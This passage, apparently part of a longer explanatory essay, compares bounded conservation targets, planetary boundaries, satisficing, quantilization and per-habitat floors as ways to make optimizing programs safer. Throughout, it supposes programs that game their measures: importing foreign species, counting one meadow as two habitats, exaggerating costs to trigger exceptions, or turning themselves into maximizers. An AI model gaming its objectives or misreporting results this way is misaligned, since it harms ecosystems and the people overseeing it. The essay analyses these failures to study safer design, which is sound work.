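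Some critics reject offsets as a license to destroy. Offsets often fail, and developers in the United States created an average of 1,600 fewer acres of wetland a year than they destroyed. But Maron, von Hase and colleagues consider offsets necessary, because some building is legitimate and abolishing offsets could shift the cost of the damage from developers to the public. They add that offsets may look unusually bad because they are judged against a clearer standard than most conservation measures. For example, protected areas in Costa Rica prevented deforestation on only about 10 percent of their land over 37 years, but nobody had promised a specific figure.

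The like-for-like rule matters more for a strong optimizer than for a mining company. If the target were more nature in total than in 2020, a program could replace every slow-growing bog with a larger area of grassland and still meet the target.

### Safe minimum standards and planetary boundaries

Decades earlier, in 1952, the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a different kind of bound, a safe minimum standard, under which people would keep enough of a species or habitat to avoid losing it irreversibly. Richard Bishop later added an exception for cases where the cost to society is unacceptably large. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would allow a developer to drain a marsh if the profit exceeded the estimated value of its last frogs. The standard would protect the frogs unless someone showed that keeping them would cost society too much. A program whose objective favored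 draining the marsh would have an incentive to exaggerate that cost, so it should not decide when the exception applies.

Planetary boundaries apply a similar idea to the whole Earth. The framework's 2023 version has two boundaries for the integrity of the biosphere:

| | Boundary | Estimated present level |
|---|---|---|
| Extinctions per million species per year | Fewer than 10 | More than 100 |
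| Share of preindustrial plant growth that people harvest or prevent | Less than 10% | About 30% |

If the world has 8 million species, the extinction boundary permits almost 80 extinctions a year, or almost 8,000 in a century. The framework also has a stricter long-term aim of about one extinction per million species per year. A program could meet the boundary for plant growth with unharvested plantations of a single fast-growing tree species, because the measure does not depend on which plants grow.

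José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that there is no good evidence for a global threshold in biodiversity loss, and that setting one could encourage people to treat any loss short of it as safe. The framework's defenders replied that a boundary marks where risk starts to rise and need not mark an abrupt change. That answers the scientific objection but not the practical one, because a program whose only target is the boundary would have no reason to prevent the extinctions that the boundary allows.

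### Why a bound might be safer

The argument for bounded targets runs roughly as follows:

1. A measure is most likely to come apart from its goal at extreme values.
2. A program with an open-ended target has a reason to seek extreme values.
3. A program with a bounded target can succeed completely at an ordinary value.
4. Once it has succeeded, nothing it does can raise its score.
5. It therefore has no reason to push the world into an extreme state.

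Suppose a reserve has 50 bird species and the target is at least 60. A new pond and a taller hedge bring the count to 62, and the program can stop. With an open-ended target, it would go on to import birds from other continents.

A bounded target gives the program no reason to seek an extreme state, but also no reason to avoid one. If the target is at least 60 species, a reserve with 400 imported species meets it as fully as one with 62. Designers could tell the program to choose the cheapest plan among those that meet the target, but minimizing cost is itself an open-ended goal. The cheapest way to reach 60 might be to accept blurred photographs as records of species. Governments under pressure to protect a set percentage of land have similarly favored remote places that few others want.

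A bound can also be too low. If the reserve already had 90 species, a program that had to keep only 60 could let 30 disappear.

The most serious problem arises when a program maximizes the probability that it has met the bound. After one survey, it might calculate a 95 percent chance that the reserve has 60 species. Ten more surveys might raise that to 99 percent, and covering every tree with microphones might raise it to 99.99 percent. Importing 300 extra species would protect against almost any miscount. The probability never reaches 100 percent, so the program can always increase it by doing more, and the goal is open-ended again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in 2014 about a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips and keeps recounting them. Designers can reduce the problem by bounding the probability too, so that 95 percent is enough.

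### Satisficing and quantilization

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Quantilization, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also limits the search. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as the plans that human wardens tend to propose. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top share, for example the top 10 percent.

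Suppose wardens are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 would each add 2 native bird species to the reserve, and 99 would each add 10. The remaining plan would import 300 foreign species carrying diseases that would wipe out 30 native ones. This plan ranks first because it would raise the total species count by 270.

| Rule for choosing | Chance of importing birds | Average change in native species |
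|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.1% | +2.8 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1% | +9.6 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 10% | +6.0 |
| Highest-scoring plan | 100% | −30 |

Choosing from the top 10 percent makes any given plan at most ten times as likely as it was among the wardens. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the wardens' own plans, even if nobody knows which plan is harmful.

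A satisficer has no such guarantee. If it needs 8 more species and checks the plans in random order, it does exactly as well as the quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent. But if it starts with the plan most likely to pass, it will import the birds. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has noted that a satisficer may have no reason to avoid turning itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer would probably meet the bound.

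Quantilization has drawbacks too. If a program chose plans for 100 reserves separately, the chance of at least one disastrous import would be 63 percent. The method also needs a set of human plans that are reasonably safe and include some good ones. Past conservation plans include many for building ponds but none that cut the world's extinction rate tenfold, so a quantilizer that imitates them might have no adequate plan to choose for the larger goal.

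### Averages and floors

A bound on a single index still lets a program offset losses in one part of nature with gains in another. The alternative is to set a floor for each attribute, a minimum it must meet regardless of gains elsewhere. The table compares two rules using four plans, each scored on the condition of a region's forest, wetland and meadow. One rule requires an equally weighted average of at least 0.7, and the other requires every score to be at least 0.5.

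| Plan | Forest | Wetland | Meadow | Average | Passes the average? | Passes the floors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.83 | Yes | No |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |

Plan A nearly destroys the meadow, but perfect scores for the forest and wetland make up for it. Giving the meadow more weight would make plan A fail, but a program could then sacrifice the forest or the wetland with a smaller loss in the overall score. Floors of 0.5 rule out trades that push any habitat's score below that level.

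The treaty's scorecard shows how an average can hide a weak part. *COP17* (Dwyer, 2026) lists an overall score of 0.25 for both Target 1, on planning the use of land and sea, and Target 4, on halting extinctions. The indicators show 50 percent progress toward Target 1 but none toward Target 4, so all of Target 4's score must have come from the half that does not depend on indicators. Target 4 would have failed if the indicators had a separate floor.

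Floors can be too rigid. Plan C fails by a hundredth of a point, although most people would prefer it to plan B. Requiring plans to pass both rules would reject A, B and C and leave only D. A designer could also use floors to exclude the worst plans and an average to rank the rest, but the program would then maximize the average among plans that clear the floors, with all the usual dangers of maximizing a measure.

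A program that has to meet the floors at the lowest cost would degrade ecosystems that start above them if their land was valuable. A forest, wetland and meadow that all scored 0.9 would each fall to the floor of 0.5. Designers could forbid any decline from the present level, but this would block even a small loss of common meadow that would save a rare wetland.

### Conflicts, gaps and who decides

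It can be impossible to meet every floor at once. On the island with 900 hectares, a planner could not keep 400 hectares of wetland, 400 of meadow and 300 of forest, because these add up to 1,100. Someone must decide in advance which floor to relax, or have the program stop so that a person can choose. Otherwise the program might get around the conflict, for example by counting damp meadow as both meadow and wetland.

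Adding more measures makes such conflicts more likely. An agency that protected only land rated high in integrity on every global map would protect almost nothing. Mendez Angarita and colleagues instead combined the maps and identified 41.1 percent of the world's land as important, with two-thirds of it in need of urgent conservation.

Floors don't protect an attribute that nobody measures. If nobody measures beetles, and they compete for land with attributes that have floors, a program could still drive them to the lowest possible level, as the theorem about omitted attributes predicts for an open-ended index. A bound helps somewhat because the program stops taking land from the beetles once it has met every floor, but they may be gone by then.

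Scientists can estimate what will happen at a given level, but choosing the level also requires judging how much loss is acceptable and who should bear the burden. The 30 percent target came from negotiations among governments. It applies to the world as a whole, so each country can hope that others will do more. Dunne and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation that found more than half of the countries with published biodiversity plans had not committed to protecting 30 percent of their own territory.

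People who live on the land may have little say in setting the floors. Target 22 calls for Indigenous peoples and local communities to take full part in decisions, but only 38 percent of countries have national targets that cover at least half of its elements, and only 15 percent reported any quantitative data on it. If governments set floors without these communities, a program that enforced those floors could evict them more efficiently than a ministry could.

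### Whether meeting the bound is enough

Many ethical views imply that bounded targets stop rewarding improvement too soon. Once a country has protected 30 percent of its land, protecting another forest adds nothing toward a 30 percent target. Saving one more species likewise adds nothing under the extinction boundary if the rate is already below 10 per million. Rolston would object that ending any lineage is wrong, however few others end that year. A sentientist would similarly object to leaving an animal to suffer because the average for its population is already acceptable.

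Defenders can reply that a bound limits what people ask a program to do and need not describe everything they value. People could still protect the extra forest themselves. This reply works well when the program is one tool among many. It is weaker if the program could save thousands of species that people could not, because those species could be lost if it stopped at the bound. How much of that loss to accept depends on how far people trust the measure beyond the bound.

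People can recover part of the loss by raising the bound in steps and checking the results before each increase. Governments have raised the target for protected land from 17 to 30 percent, though more for political reasons than for safety. A more cautious approach would have required them to first check whether the 17 percent had protected any wildlife.
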